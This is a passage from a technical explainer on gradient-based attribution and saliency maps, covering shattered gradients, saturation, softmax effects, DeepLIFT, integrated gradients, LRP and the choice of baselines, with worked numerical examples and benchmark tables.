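| The same, with each layer's contribution scaled by 0.1 | roughly in proportion to 1/√L | 0.7 |

Batch normalization has opposite effects in plain and residual networks. Without it, the units in the upper layers of a plain network tend to be on for every input or off for every input, so two inputs share more paths than assumed. Batch normalization makes most units respond to about half of the inputs. This uses the ReLUs more efficiently, but in a plain network it also shatters the gradients.

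Balduzzi and colleagues used input gradients to diagnose a training problem. Training needs the gradient with respect to the weights, which contains the derivative of the output with respect to a hidden unit. A hidden unit is an input to the layers above it, so they could study the input gradient of a small network instead of the more complicated weight gradient.

Shattering can hinder training in two ways. Optimizers with momentum keep moving in the direction of recent gradients, which helps only if the gradients at nearby points agree. Training also averages the gradients of many examples, and unrelated gradients largely cancel, so the average can be small even when each example's gradient has a normal size. For example, the average of 256 unrelated gradients of equal length is about a sixteenth as long as each of them. In convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, the ratio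 of a batch's average gradient to the spread within the batch shrank much faster with depth in plain networks than in residual ones.

The remedy that Balduzzi and colleagues proposed is called the "looks linear" initialization. Each unit outputs both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the next layer starts with weights W for the former and −W for the latter. Since

W·ReLU(x) − W·ReLU(−x) = Wx,

the network is linear at first, and its gradient is the same at every input. It becomes nonlinear as training changes the two sets of weights separately. In tests on CIFAR-10 with up to 198 layers, plain networks with this initialization did about as well as residual networks. An ordinary ReLU network of the greatest depth scored below 40 percent, the accuracy of a linear model.

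Balduzzi and colleagues took this as confirmation that shattering causes much of the difficulty. But they also made the initial weights orthogonal, which brought the network close to dynamical isometry as well as preventing shattering at the start, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Their theory also covers only untrained networks. They expected shattering to decrease during training and left its effect on learning as an open problem.

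### What a saliency map leaves out

Software for displaying saliency maps usually divides each map by its largest value so that the brightest pixel is white. If four pixels have gradients of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the displayed values are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. If all four gradients are a billion times smaller, the displayed values are the same. A vanishing gradient therefore doesn't change the picture until the numbers are too small for the computer to store. With 32-bit numbers, a chain of sigmoid units with weights of 1 would need about 70 layers to reach that point.

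Even without rescaling, a map for one class shows one row of the Jacobian. In a network with more inputs than classes, the length of that row lies between the smallest and largest singular values but does not determine either. Comparing the maps for several classes gives a little more information, because if one singular value is far larger than the others, every row points in nearly the same direction and the rescaled maps look alike. But that resemblance would not prove that training had gone wrong. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) cites measurements by Oymak and colleagues in which networks often had a few large singular values after successful training.

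A single map cannot reveal shattering either, because shattering concerns how the gradient changes between inputs. In an untrained fully connected network, the random weights of the first layer make any map look like noise, whether the network has two layers or fifty. Comparing the maps for two neighbouring inputs could reveal shattering, even after rescaling, since multiplying a map by a constant doesn't change its correlation with another map. The maps must keep their signs, however, because two unrelated noise maps have a cosine similarity of about 0 with signs, but about 0.64 after the software takes absolute values.

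People also usually make saliency maps after training, whereas the theory concerns networks at the start of training. Successful training changes a network's weights and singular values, and people seldom try to explain the predictions of a network that never learned.

To judge trainability, we would need the unscaled length of the gradient at every layer, measured on many inputs before training. The median length is more useful than the mean, which a few extreme cases can dominate. We would also need the largest and smallest singular values of the Jacobian, and the correlation between signed gradients at neighbouring inputs. Computing the whole Jacobian for one image takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 passes for a network with 1,000 classes. These measurements still omit the activations, which also affect the weight gradient.

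### Jacobian statistics in 2025 and 2026

Recent research uses several of these raw statistics, mostly to choose initial weights. In *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, Alekseev (2026) calculated how the average size of the Jacobian between two layers of a transformer grows with depth, and the results matched measurements in deep vision transformers. The Jacobian grows as a power of depth when layer normalization, which rescales the activations within each layer, comes before each block. It grows much faster when tanh-like functions replace the normalization, which helps explain why transformers with these functions need careful tuning. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) uses a related theory to draw diagrams of which initial settings make a transformer trainable, and to predict how strong the skip connections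 must be for a network of a given depth.

*A new initialisation to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal Neural network* (2025) uses the largest singular value of the whole network's Jacobian to test initial weights for networks with sine activation functions. This value stayed near 1 at every depth with the proposed weights, but grew steadily or collapsed with the other schemes. The new weights still did not achieve full dynamical isometry. *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026) aims to reduce the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values in attention layers. The method improved results on images, language and long sequences, but it lowers only an upper bound on the ratio, so the gains are indirect evidence that the ratio itself matters.

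Evenness may also matter later in training. A network that learns a series of tasks can gradually lose its ability to learn new ones. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) counters this with a penalty that keeps the singular values of each layer's Jacobian close to 1 throughout training. The penalty preserved the ability to learn in supervised and reinforcement-learning tests, and it can also revive dead ReLUs.

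The closest relative of a saliency map in this research is a score for comparing network designs before training any of them. *BaLeNAS* (2021) credits Mellor and colleagues with discovering that the correlation between an untrained network's input gradients for different images can indicate how accurate the design will be after training. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey, gives the formula. A program computes the input gradient for each image in a batch, forms the matrix of correlations between the gradients and finds its eigenvalues λᵢ. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

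−Σ (λᵢ + 1/λᵢ).

For two images whose gradients have a correlation of 0, both eigenvalues are 1 and the score is −4. With a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1 and the score falls to about −12.5. The method therefore gives higher scores to designs whose gradients are unrelated, the property that Balduzzi and colleagues blamed for poor training. Both findings can be true, because a network whose gradient is the same for every image is linear and cannot separate complicated classes, while a network whose gradient changes unpredictably between almost identical images is hard to train. But a low correlation alone doesn't show whether a network is flexible or has shattered gradients.

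Designers still use the score, usually with others. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) combines it with two other scores by majority vote. In most of the tests, this combination ranked designs better than one that replaced the score with the size of the weights.

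## Why can an input that matters receive a gradient near zero?

Even in a network with well-chosen initial weights that trained successfully, an input that determines the output can have a near-zero gradient. This happens when the input has already raised the output as far as it can, so a small change in the input barely changes the output. The input then appears dark in a saliency map because the map shows the size of the gradient.

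### Plateaus in small functions

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave an example with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The output equals x from x = 0 to x = 1. Above x = 1, the ReLU receives a negative number and outputs 0, so the function's output stays at 1. At x = 2 the output is 1 higher than at x = 0, but the slope is 0. The slope at x = 0.5 is 1, so increasing the input from 0.5 to 2 removes it from the saliency map.

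Multiplying each gradient by its input, as the brain maps of 1995 did, estimates how far the output would fall if the input dropped to zero. At x = 0.5 the estimate is 0.5, which is correct. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the estimate is 2 × 0 = 0, but the output would actually fall by 1.

A small but nonzero slope can also understate an input's effect. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, used the smooth function 1 − e^(−5x), whose slope is 5e^(−5x). Between x = 0 and x = 1, the output rises by 0.993 while the slope drops from 5 to 0.034. Gradient times input at x = 1 is also 0.034, about 29 times smaller than the change in output.

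When a function of two inputs reaches a plateau, both inputs can receive a gradient near zero even though both matter. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), where either input alone can bring the output to 1.

| Function | Input | Rise in output from zero input | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | x = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 − e^(−5x) | x = 1 | 0.993 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
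| 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) | x₁ = x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Deleting one input at a time doesn't help in the last case, because the other input keeps the output at 1. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation also fail. The ReLU feeds the output with a weight of −1, so the signal propagated back to it is negative and both methods discard it.

The same thing happens to scores for hidden units. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives the example of a hidden unit y = 2x whose value the next layer caps at 1. At x = 1 the unit's activation is 2 and the gradient is 0, so their product is 0, although the output depends entirely on this unit. *A-FMI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) points out the same weakness in Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients.

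Sundararajan and colleagues addressed this problem with a requirement they called sensitivity. If an input and a baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero score. In the first example, the gradient at x = 2 violates this requirement. Methods that satisfy it must use information from beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the input, usually by comparing the input with the baseline.

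### What makes a trained network flat

Sigmoid and tanh units flatten at both ends of their range, and some networks use them in those flat regions. An LSTM's gates, for example, are sigmoids. A gate that is firmly open or shut has a slope near zero, yet its state may determine whether an early word affects the output at all. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) tested this on LSTMs with adjustable saturation. When the relevant unit was almost completely saturated, gradient times input produced heatmaps that were zero everywhere.

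A ReLU never flattens at high inputs, but a network of ReLUs can. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1, because the negative weights turn the ReLU's lower limit into an upper limit on the output. A ReLU can also affect the output by being inactive, even though no gradient passes through it. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), the first paper on the attribution method DeepLIFT, gives an example in which changing two inputs from 0 to −1 switches off a ReLU whose activation had been 2, and the output falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The gradients for both inputs are then zero, although the two inputs caused the entire fall.

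A zero gradient at an inactive ReLU is not always a mistake. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) with both inputs at 0 to show that an input with zero gradient can still matter at other input values. In this example, though, the output is also 0, and neither input has contributed to it. The zero gradient is a fault only if we want to know what could change the output, rather than what produced it.

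Inactive ReLUs are common in networks that work well. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) found that far fewer than half of the units were active for a given input in the trained transformers it examined, and convolutional networks show a weaker form of the same pattern. Different inputs activate different units, so most inactive units are not dead and can still learn from other examples. The output can still change with the input when many units are inactive, because the gradient can pass through the active ones.

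Redundant evidence comes from what the network has learned rather than from any one activation function. If a wheel and a bonnet are each enough to identify a car, the second adds little once the first is present. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested attribution methods on images containing two patches, either of which was enough for the same prediction. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small region that preserves the prediction, tended to select one patch, while most other methods highlighted both. But guided backpropagation also highlighted a patch that had no influence on the output, so the fact that it highlighted both redundant patches is not good evidence that it had detected their shared role.

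### The softmax, and explaining the logit instead

A classifier's softmax adds a plateau of its own. When the probability p of a class is 0.999, its derivative with respect to the class's own logit is

p(1 − p) = 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.000999,

about 250 times smaller than the maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. The other logits also affect the probability. Rearranging the derivative given by Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, separates the two effects:

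gradient of p = p(1 − p) × (gradient of the class's logit − average gradient of the rival logits),

where each rival counts in proportion to its probability. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every pixel. It makes the whole map fainter but leaves the relative brightness of its pixels alone, and software that rescales the map removes it. It does matter when we compare scores across images or add up gradients from several inputs.

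Taking the gradient of the logit instead of the final output avoids saturation in the last sigmoid or softmax. In another example from the 2016 DeepLIFT paper, a network outputs the sigmoid of x₁ + x₂, and both inputs are 100. The gradient of the output is practically zero, but the gradient of the sum inside the sigmoid is 1 for each input. Using the logit doesn't help if an earlier part of the network saturates, as in 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), which is constant when x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1.

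The logit's gradient also leaves out the comparison with rival classes. If every logit rises by 2 per unit of a pixel's brightness, each logit's gradient is 2, but the probabilities do not change. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proved that, before negative values are cut off, Grad-CAM's heatmap for a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's logit heatmap and those of its rivals. The subtraction can remove regions that support another class just as strongly.

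Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two classifiers that always give the same probabilities can therefore have completely different logit gradients. For example, adding ten times the brightness of one corner pixel to every logit would give that pixel a large gradient for every class. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on the image classifier VGG19, where altering the logits in this way distorted Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from the logits but not those computed from the probabilities.

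These alterations are deliberate and do not show that ordinary training produces such distortions. Srinivas and Fleuret were puzzled that logit gradients in normally trained networks look as sensible as they do. Still, a single logit is a poor choice for explaining why the network preferred one class to another. The difference between two logits is better, because anything added to both cancels and the factor p(1 − p) does not appear. The 2016 DeepLIFT paper made a similar correction by subtracting each final-layer input's average weight across the classes from its weight for each class.

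Lerma and Lucas recommended probabilities in general, but thought that methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, might do better with logits.

### Dimming images until the network reacts

These examples don't show how often saturation occurs in a large trained network. *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), looked for it in Inception, a 22-layer image classifier with 1,000 classes. In a photograph that the network labelled "reflex camera" with probability 0.9938, most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out parts of those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, and most of the large gradients still lay outside the camera.

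The gradients may have accurately measured the effect of small changes to those pixels, since blacking them out is a large change. But the experiment shows that a viewer relying on the gradients would have misjudged which pixels the network needed.

The researchers then took 30 random ImageNet images and multiplied every pixel value by a number α, which they raised from 0 (black) to 1 (the original image). At each step they recorded the probability of the class that the network chose for the original image. Every curve flattened as α grew, most by about α = 0.2. The softmax limit could not be the whole explanation, because the curves flattened even for images with a final probability well below 1, and the logits flattened as well.

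The intermediate layers also saturated. In the deepest Inception layer, which has 50,176 units, the activations for a dimmed image pointed in almost the same direction as those for the original once α passed 0.6 (a cosine distance below 0.01). For the camera photograph, the average size of the probability's gradient was large at low α and almost zero at full brightness. In the dim images, the largest gradients lay on the camera, and the region above it gained importance only at higher α.

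Other networks also saturated, to varying degrees. In a network that predicts whether molecules are active against a biological target, the curves for 25 active molecules were flat only between about α = 0.9 and 1. An LSTM language model gave the word "than" a probability of 0.53 after "the shareholders claimed more", but the gradient-based scores of the four preceding words ranged only from −0.0021 to 0.0054. The score for "more", the obvious clue that "than" would follow, was slightly negative.

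Some of the flatness in the image network may be a virtue. A camera in dim light is still a camera, and a good classifier should recognise it. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that the training set contained some dark images. Dimming also changes all the pixels at once, so a curve can be flat even if the individual gradients are not small. By the chain rule, the slope of the curve at full brightness is

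Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ,

the sum of gradient times input over all the pixels. Two pixels with values of 1 and gradients of 3 and −3 would contribute nothing to it.

Later measurements suggest that this cancellation matters. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured how far an image had to move from a blank baseline before its logit completed 90 percent of its total rise. They averaged over 2,500 images and used logits, which removes the softmax from the comparison.

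| Network | Average α at 90 percent of the rise |
|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 |

In the plotted example, the gradient's length peaked while the logit was rising and was smaller on the plateau, but still well above zero. A saliency map of a saturated logit may therefore contain many sizeable gradients whose effects largely cancel when the image gets brighter, which makes saturation harder to notice than in the one-input examples.

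### Did these papers connect saturation with training?

In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that the Inception network saturated even though it was accurate. They noted that one might expect otherwise, citing Glorot and Bengio's finding that saturation keeps networks from reaching good solutions. They hypothesized that the gradients of important features are healthy early in training and saturate only after the network has learned those features well enough.

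They did not test this, which would have required plotting the same dimming curves for copies of the network saved during training. Algebra gives the hypothesis some support. In a plain ReLU network whose biases start at zero, multiplying the input by α before training multiplies every logit by α, so the logit curves start as straight lines and any plateau must develop later. The hypothesis also fits the distinction between saturated units and saturated outputs. Glorot and Bengio had measured hidden units in networks that were training poorly, whereas Inception's outputs had flattened on images it already recognised.

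The paper ends by raising the possibility that gradients from scaled-down inputs might help counter saturation during training. This is a rare case of an idea moving from attribution towards training, but it remained a suggestion.

Shrikumar and colleagues did not make the connection in the first DeepLIFT paper, published earlier in 2016. They described sigmoid and tanh gates as having "vanishing gradients", but they meant that the slope at a single gate was close to zero, not that a product of slopes shrank over many layers or steps. They cited no research on training difficulties as such, and they cited the 1997 LSTM paper only as an example of a network with gates.

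## How do DeepLIFT and integrated gradients deal with saturation, and how well do they work?

At x = 2, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a slope of zero, but its output is 1 higher than at x = 0. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients explain this rise instead of the slope. They compare the network's output for the input with its output for a baseline, such as a black image, and divide the difference among the input features. The scores add up to the difference, a property called completeness, so they cannot all be zero when the output has changed.

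### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues run the network on the input and on the baseline, which they call the reference. For every unit they record Δ, the difference between its two activations. They then define a multiplier from a unit x to a later unit t:

multiplier = (the part of Δt that Δx accounts for) / Δx.

A multiplier is like a slope measured over the whole distance from the reference instead of over a tiny step. Multipliers have a chain rule. We multiply them along each route through the network and add the products, so one backward pass gives the multiplier from every input to the output. An input's score is its multiplier times its difference from the reference.

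For a weighted sum, the multipliers are the weights. For an activation function, the Rescale rule divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its total input. If the total input has hardly changed, the program uses the ordinary slope to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. Here is the calculation for 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a reference of 0 and an input of 2.

| Quantity | At the reference | At the input | Change | Multiplier from the row above |
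|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 | |
| 1 − x | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The product of the multipliers is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, so DeepLIFT attributes the whole rise to x. Ordinary backpropagation would give 0 instead of 0.5.

The Rescale rule also removes sudden jumps in scores. A ReLU with a bias of −10 outputs 0.01 when its input is 10.01. As the input rises from 9.99 to 10.01, its gradient-times-input score jumps from 0 to 10.01, while its Rescale score rises only from 0 to 0.01.

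The Rescale rule can give a score of 0 to an input that matters when a unit receives both positive and negative changes. For example, a network can compute the smaller of two numbers as x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). With x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a reference of zero, the output rises by 1. The Rescale rule gives x₂ a score of 3 for its direct effect and −3 for its effect through the ReLU, a total of 0, and gives the full 1 to x₁, even though the output would fall to 0 if either number were 0.

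The RevealCancel rule separates the positive and negative parts of the change and averages each part's effect over the two orders in which they could be added. In this example, the positive part is 3 and the negative part is −1. The positive part raises the ReLU's output by 3 if added first and by 2 if added second, for an average of 2.5. The negative part changes the output by 0 if added first and by −1 if added second, for an average of −0.5. After subtraction, x₁ and x₂ each get 0.5. This averaging approximates the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint gain by averaging each player's contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. When the whole change has one sign, as in 1 − ReLU(1 − x), RevealCancel agrees with Rescale and x again gets 1.

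### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues kept the ordinary gradient but took it at many points. Their method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way:

score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα, with the derivative taken at x′ + α(x − x′).

For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the slope along the path from 0 to 2 is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope of 0.5 by the distance of 2, giving x a score of 1, the same as DeepLIFT. For the two-input version, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) with both inputs at 1, both methods give each input 0.5.

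A program replaces the integral with a sum over m equal steps:

score of input i ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ, with the derivative taken at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1 to m.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5 percent of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advised users to check that the scores add up to the difference in output, and to use more steps if not. In the example, 20 steps give 0.9 and 300 steps give 0.993, if the program sets the slope at the corner to 0.

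This check works because the exact integral is complete. At each point on the path, the output's rate of change is the sum of each derivative times the distance its input travels, and integrating this rate gives the total change. Completeness guarantees sensitivity, the requirement that the plain gradient violated, because if only one input differs from the baseline, it must receive the whole difference in output.

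The method also has a property that DeepLIFT lacks, implementation invariance. If two networks give the same output for every possible input, their attributions should match too. Gradients depend only on the function a network computes, so integrated gradients satisfy this automatically. DeepLIFT does not, because its multipliers are ratios of finite changes, and the result can depend on how the network splits the calculation into units. Sundararajan and colleagues gave this pair of networks:

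f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The networks f and g give the same output for every input, and at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 that output is 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same scores for f, but 2 and −1 for g.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the straight line is the natural path because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two interchangeable inputs with equal values. Averaging over several paths can also achieve this, as the Shapley value does. If a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1, whereas the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice somewhat subjective, while Shrikumar and colleagues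 called giving all the credit to one input misleading. Only an increase in the smaller number would raise the output, but both numbers had to be above zero for the output to reach 1. The better answer depends on which of these facts the user wants to know.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. Its basic rule needs no baseline. It takes the logit as the relevance of the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit's relevance goes to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they add to its total input:

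rᵢ = Σⱼ rⱼ × wⱼᵢ aᵢ / (zⱼ ± ε).

Here aᵢ is the activation of the lower unit i, wⱼᵢ is the weight connecting it to the upper unit j, and zⱼ is the total input to j. The small constant ε has the same sign as zⱼ and prevents division by zero. If two lower units add 3 and 1 to the total input of an upper unit with a relevance of 2, they receive relevances of about 1.5 and 0.5.

The rule does not use the slope of the activation function, so it handles some saturated units well. For a tanh unit with an input of 1 and a weight of 5, it assigns the input almost the full output of 0.9999, whereas gradient times input assigns it 0.0009. But for 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the inactive ReLU contributes nothing to the output, so the bias of 1 receives all the relevance and x receives none. Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2016 that the basic rule reduces to gradient times input when all the activation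 functions are piecewise linear, like ReLU.

In a ReLU network without biases, the Rescale rule, integrated gradients, basic LRP and gradient times input all agree when the baseline is zero. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so the output cannot level off between the baseline and the input. RevealCancel can still differ from these four methods, as it does when the network computes the smaller of two numbers. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) extends the agreement between Rescale, LRP and gradient times input to any activation function that passes through the origin, but the tanh unit is a counterexample.

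### Tests with known answers

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on an MNIST digit classifier with 99.2 percent accuracy. They used each method to choose up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, whose removal should turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. Removing the pixels chosen by DeepLIFT with RevealCancel changed the network's scores the most. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, and the researchers took this as a sign that saturation is uncommon on MNIST. DeepLIFT's success in this test is therefore not evidence that it handles saturation better.

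Another experiment used artificial DNA sequences with short patterns, called motifs, inserted at known places. One of the network's tasks was to detect whether a sequence contained both of two motifs, which resembles taking the smaller of two numbers. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave a clear motif a score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this, but it added noise in the convolutional layers, so the best version of DeepLIFT kept the Rescale rule there.

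In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao set all the weights by hand so that the networks' workings were known exactly. One network decided whether a string contained certain pairs of letters in order, such as an "a" followed at any distance by a "b". It counted letters in steps of tanh(u), and raising u made it more saturated. For the string "accb", gradient times input was zero everywhere at u = 8, while integrated gradients still gave non-zero scores at u = 64. The networks with u = 8, 16 and 64 classified every string identically, and their step sizes differed by less than 0.001, but their integrated gradients heatmaps looked different. Implementation invariance applies only to exactly equal functions, so it does not guarantee similar explanations for nearly equal ones.

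Hao also built a second network, which did the same task by tracking a state instead of counting. In an ablation test on 100 strings, a program repeatedly deleted the letter with the highest score until none of the pairs remained. The table gives the average percentage of each string that was deleted, where lower is better.

| Method | Counting network | State-tracking network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
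| Deleting one letter at a time (occlusion) | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Plain gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated gradients performed close to the best possible level on one network and close to chance on the other, although both networks solve the task perfectly. We would not know which kind of solution a trained network had learned.

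In a third network, which predicted closing brackets, the units were so saturated that even integrated gradients were zero everywhere. Exact integrated gradients cannot all be zero if the output differs from its baseline value, so the numerical sum probably skipped a very narrow rise in the output. For example, tanh(1000x) rises by 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, almost entirely before x = 0.003. With 50 equal steps, the sum first samples the gradient at x = 0.02, where the curve is already flat, so the computed score is practically zero. The completeness check would reveal this error.

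LRP failed for another reason. Its basic rule gives no relevance to a unit with an activation of zero, so the unit has none to pass back. A fourth network's memory rose one step for every "a" and fell one step for every "b", so it returned to zero after equal numbers of each. As Hao made the gates more saturated, the memory came closer to exactly zero. The share of test strings with a blank heatmap for an opening with equal numbers of each letter rose from 0.2 to 99.8 percent, while the network's accuracy rose from 90.1 to 100 percent.

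These networks are extreme by design, and trained LSTMs are probably less saturated. Still, the tests show that a method can satisfy completeness and use a baseline without producing a useful explanation.

### The flat part of the path

Integrated gradients include the gradients on the plateau as well as those on the rise. Miglani and colleagues split the path at the point where the logit had completed 90 percent of its rise, and found that the plateau contributed larger scores overall than the rise, even though the output hardly changes there. The Euclidean norm of the plateau's scores was about 2.5 times that of the rise's scores on Inception-v3, about 1.8 times on ResNet-50 and about 1.7 times on VGG-19.

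Integrated gradients were meant to solve saturation, but in these networks the saturated part of the path, where the output plateaus, dominated the result. On Inception-v3, the complete map was more similar to the map from the plateau (cosine similarity 0.88) than to the map from the part of the path where the output rises (0.63). Individual scores from the plateau can be large because completeness limits only their sum, and positive and negative scores cancel.

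Miglani and colleagues proposed using only the rise, which they called Left IG. They tested it by removing pixels in order of score, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and measuring the area between the two resulting curves of the network's output. Left IG increased this area by 10 to 17 percent on the three networks. It also made the maps 5 to 16 percent less sensitive to small random changes in the image. These gains are modest, but the drawback is small because the scores still add up to 90 percent of the change in output.

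In *Integrated Decision Gradients*, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) replaced the sharp cut with a gradual one. They multiplied each gradient by the output's rate of change at that point on the path, and sampled more densely where the output rose fastest. In one example, 31 of the 50 sampling points fell in the first fifth of the path.

They tested the method on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. In an insertion test, a program starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so the network's confidence rises quickly if the map is good. In a deletion test, it blacks out those pixels first, so confidence falls quickly if the map is good. The results for ResNet-101 were as follows.

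| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.498 | 0.181 |
| Left IG | 0.535 | 0.148 |
| Integrated decision gradients | 0.592 | 0.108 |

Integrated decision gradients also beat two methods with curved paths, and came first in all twelve comparisons across three networks and four tests. The new weighting accounted for only part of the improvement. In a separate experiment, it raised the insertion score from 0.513 to 0.546 on its own, and better placement of points then raised the score to 0.586.

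Walker and colleagues claimed that their method preserves completeness, but under their formula the scores add up to the integral of the squared rate of change, which generally differs from the total change. In 1 − ReLU(1 − x), for example, x gets a score of 2 when the output rises by 1.

The weighting can also erase real effects that cancel. With the function x₁ − x₂, a baseline of zero and both inputs at 1, the output is 0 along the whole path. Integrated gradients give scores of 1 and −1, which correctly describe two opposing effects, but integrated decision gradients give 0 and 0. The experiments suggest that the gradients on the plateaus of image classifiers are mostly noise, but they do not establish this for every network. Miglani and colleagues sensibly advised users to plot the output and gradients along the path before deciding what to leave out.

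### Choosing a baseline and a path

The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for any input that equals its baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel therefore gets a score of zero, even if the network needs the black stripes to recognize a zebra. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes this weakness and a remedy called expected gradients, which averages the scores over many baselines drawn from the data.

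The baseline can determine the sign of an input's score. If the output equals x and the input is 1, the score is 1 with a baseline of 0 and −1 with a baseline of 2. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's score is near zero. Both conditions matter, because an imperceptible change to a photograph of a microscope can bring its "elephant" score to zero, but the photograph still shows a microscope. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues used the average frequency of each letter as the baseline, or averaged the results over baselines made by shuffling the sequence.

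Defenders of baselines reply that every explanation of this kind makes a comparison, and that it is better to make the comparison explicit. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts this as an advantage, but also points out a problem in models of physical systems. The average state of a system may never occur, and a straight path between two realistic states may cross impossible ones. The network was not trained on such states, so its gradients there may be meaningless.

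*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) reduces the dependence on one baseline by averaging over baselines along the path. This can bring saturation back. If the baselines are spread evenly, the gradient at each point is weighted by α, so the points nearest the input count most. In 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the attribution to x would be 0.25 instead of 1, because many of the baselines lie on the plateau.

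Other researchers have changed the path. Guided integrated gradients changes the inputs with small gradients first. *IG2* (2024) uses the network's gradients to construct both the baseline and a path that avoids plateaus, and *EAP-GP* (2025) applies a similar path to connections inside language models. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds the broad structure of an image before its details and reports cleaner maps. For the same image and the same change in output, these paths can assign each pixel a different share of the change.

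### What complete attributions cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether attributions can show how a network would respond if one input changed. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help. The researchers proved that, for networks of ordinary complexity, no test based only on a complete and linear attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing. An attribution is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value, are both complete and linear.

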